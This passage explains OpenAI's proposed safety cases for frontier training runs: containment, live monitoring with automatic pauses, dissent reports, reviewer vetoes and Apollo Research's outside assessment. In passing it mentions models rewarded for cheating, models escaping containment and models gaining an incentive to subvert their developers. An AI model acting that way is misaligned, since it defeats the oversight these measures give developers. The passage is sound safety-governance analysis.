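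OpenAI went further on 28 September 2026. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it proposed requiring structured safety documents before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. It aspires to make these full safety cases, but acknowledges that such cases are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that developers did not foresee.

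The documents would cover three kinds of protection. Alignment training includes repairing training tasks that reward cheating. Containment keeps the model inside an isolated computing environment. Live monitoring includes an automatic pause if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.

According to 卜 in the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), the proposal also has another member of staff look for flaws in the safety case, estimate the risk independently, and write a dissent report. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to verify the argument. If a new problem, such as a security vulnerability, might invalidate the case, the company must start a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

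Assurance 2.0 treats defeaters similarly, in that an open doubt leaves a claim unsupported until someone has investigated it. The individual veto may also help with D2.2, the worry that commercial pressure will prevent a shutdown, because one unconvinced reviewer could stop the work. But the reviewers are all senior people at the same company, so they may feel the same pressure.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment. New tools, retrieved documents and customers' fine-tuning would therefore fall outside them. A later training update could fall within them, which would be useful if it might restore a reduced ability. But the three kinds of protection concern whether the model behaves as intended and whether it can escape. A training run could satisfy all three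 and still make the model better at writing exploits for a user who asks. To catch this, the developer would have to add a claim that the run does not restore the ability, and test checkpoints during training.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company had introduced safety cases into its process by November. A model now needs a safety review before it can move from research to internal use, and another before external release. OpenAI evaluates the model and its safeguards together at each stage, so a model whose dangerous capability had been reduced could still fail a later review because it had gained access to more tools. OpenAI writes that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, so it is unclear how often anyone outside the project team does.

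Apollo Research, an outside assessor, will assess four claims about OpenAI's models, including that training did not give them an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. Under the terms that thezvi quotes, Apollo can publish a finding based on conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. A similar arrangement would suit a capability reduction, where staff may know about failed attempts or awkward test results that are not in the written safety case.
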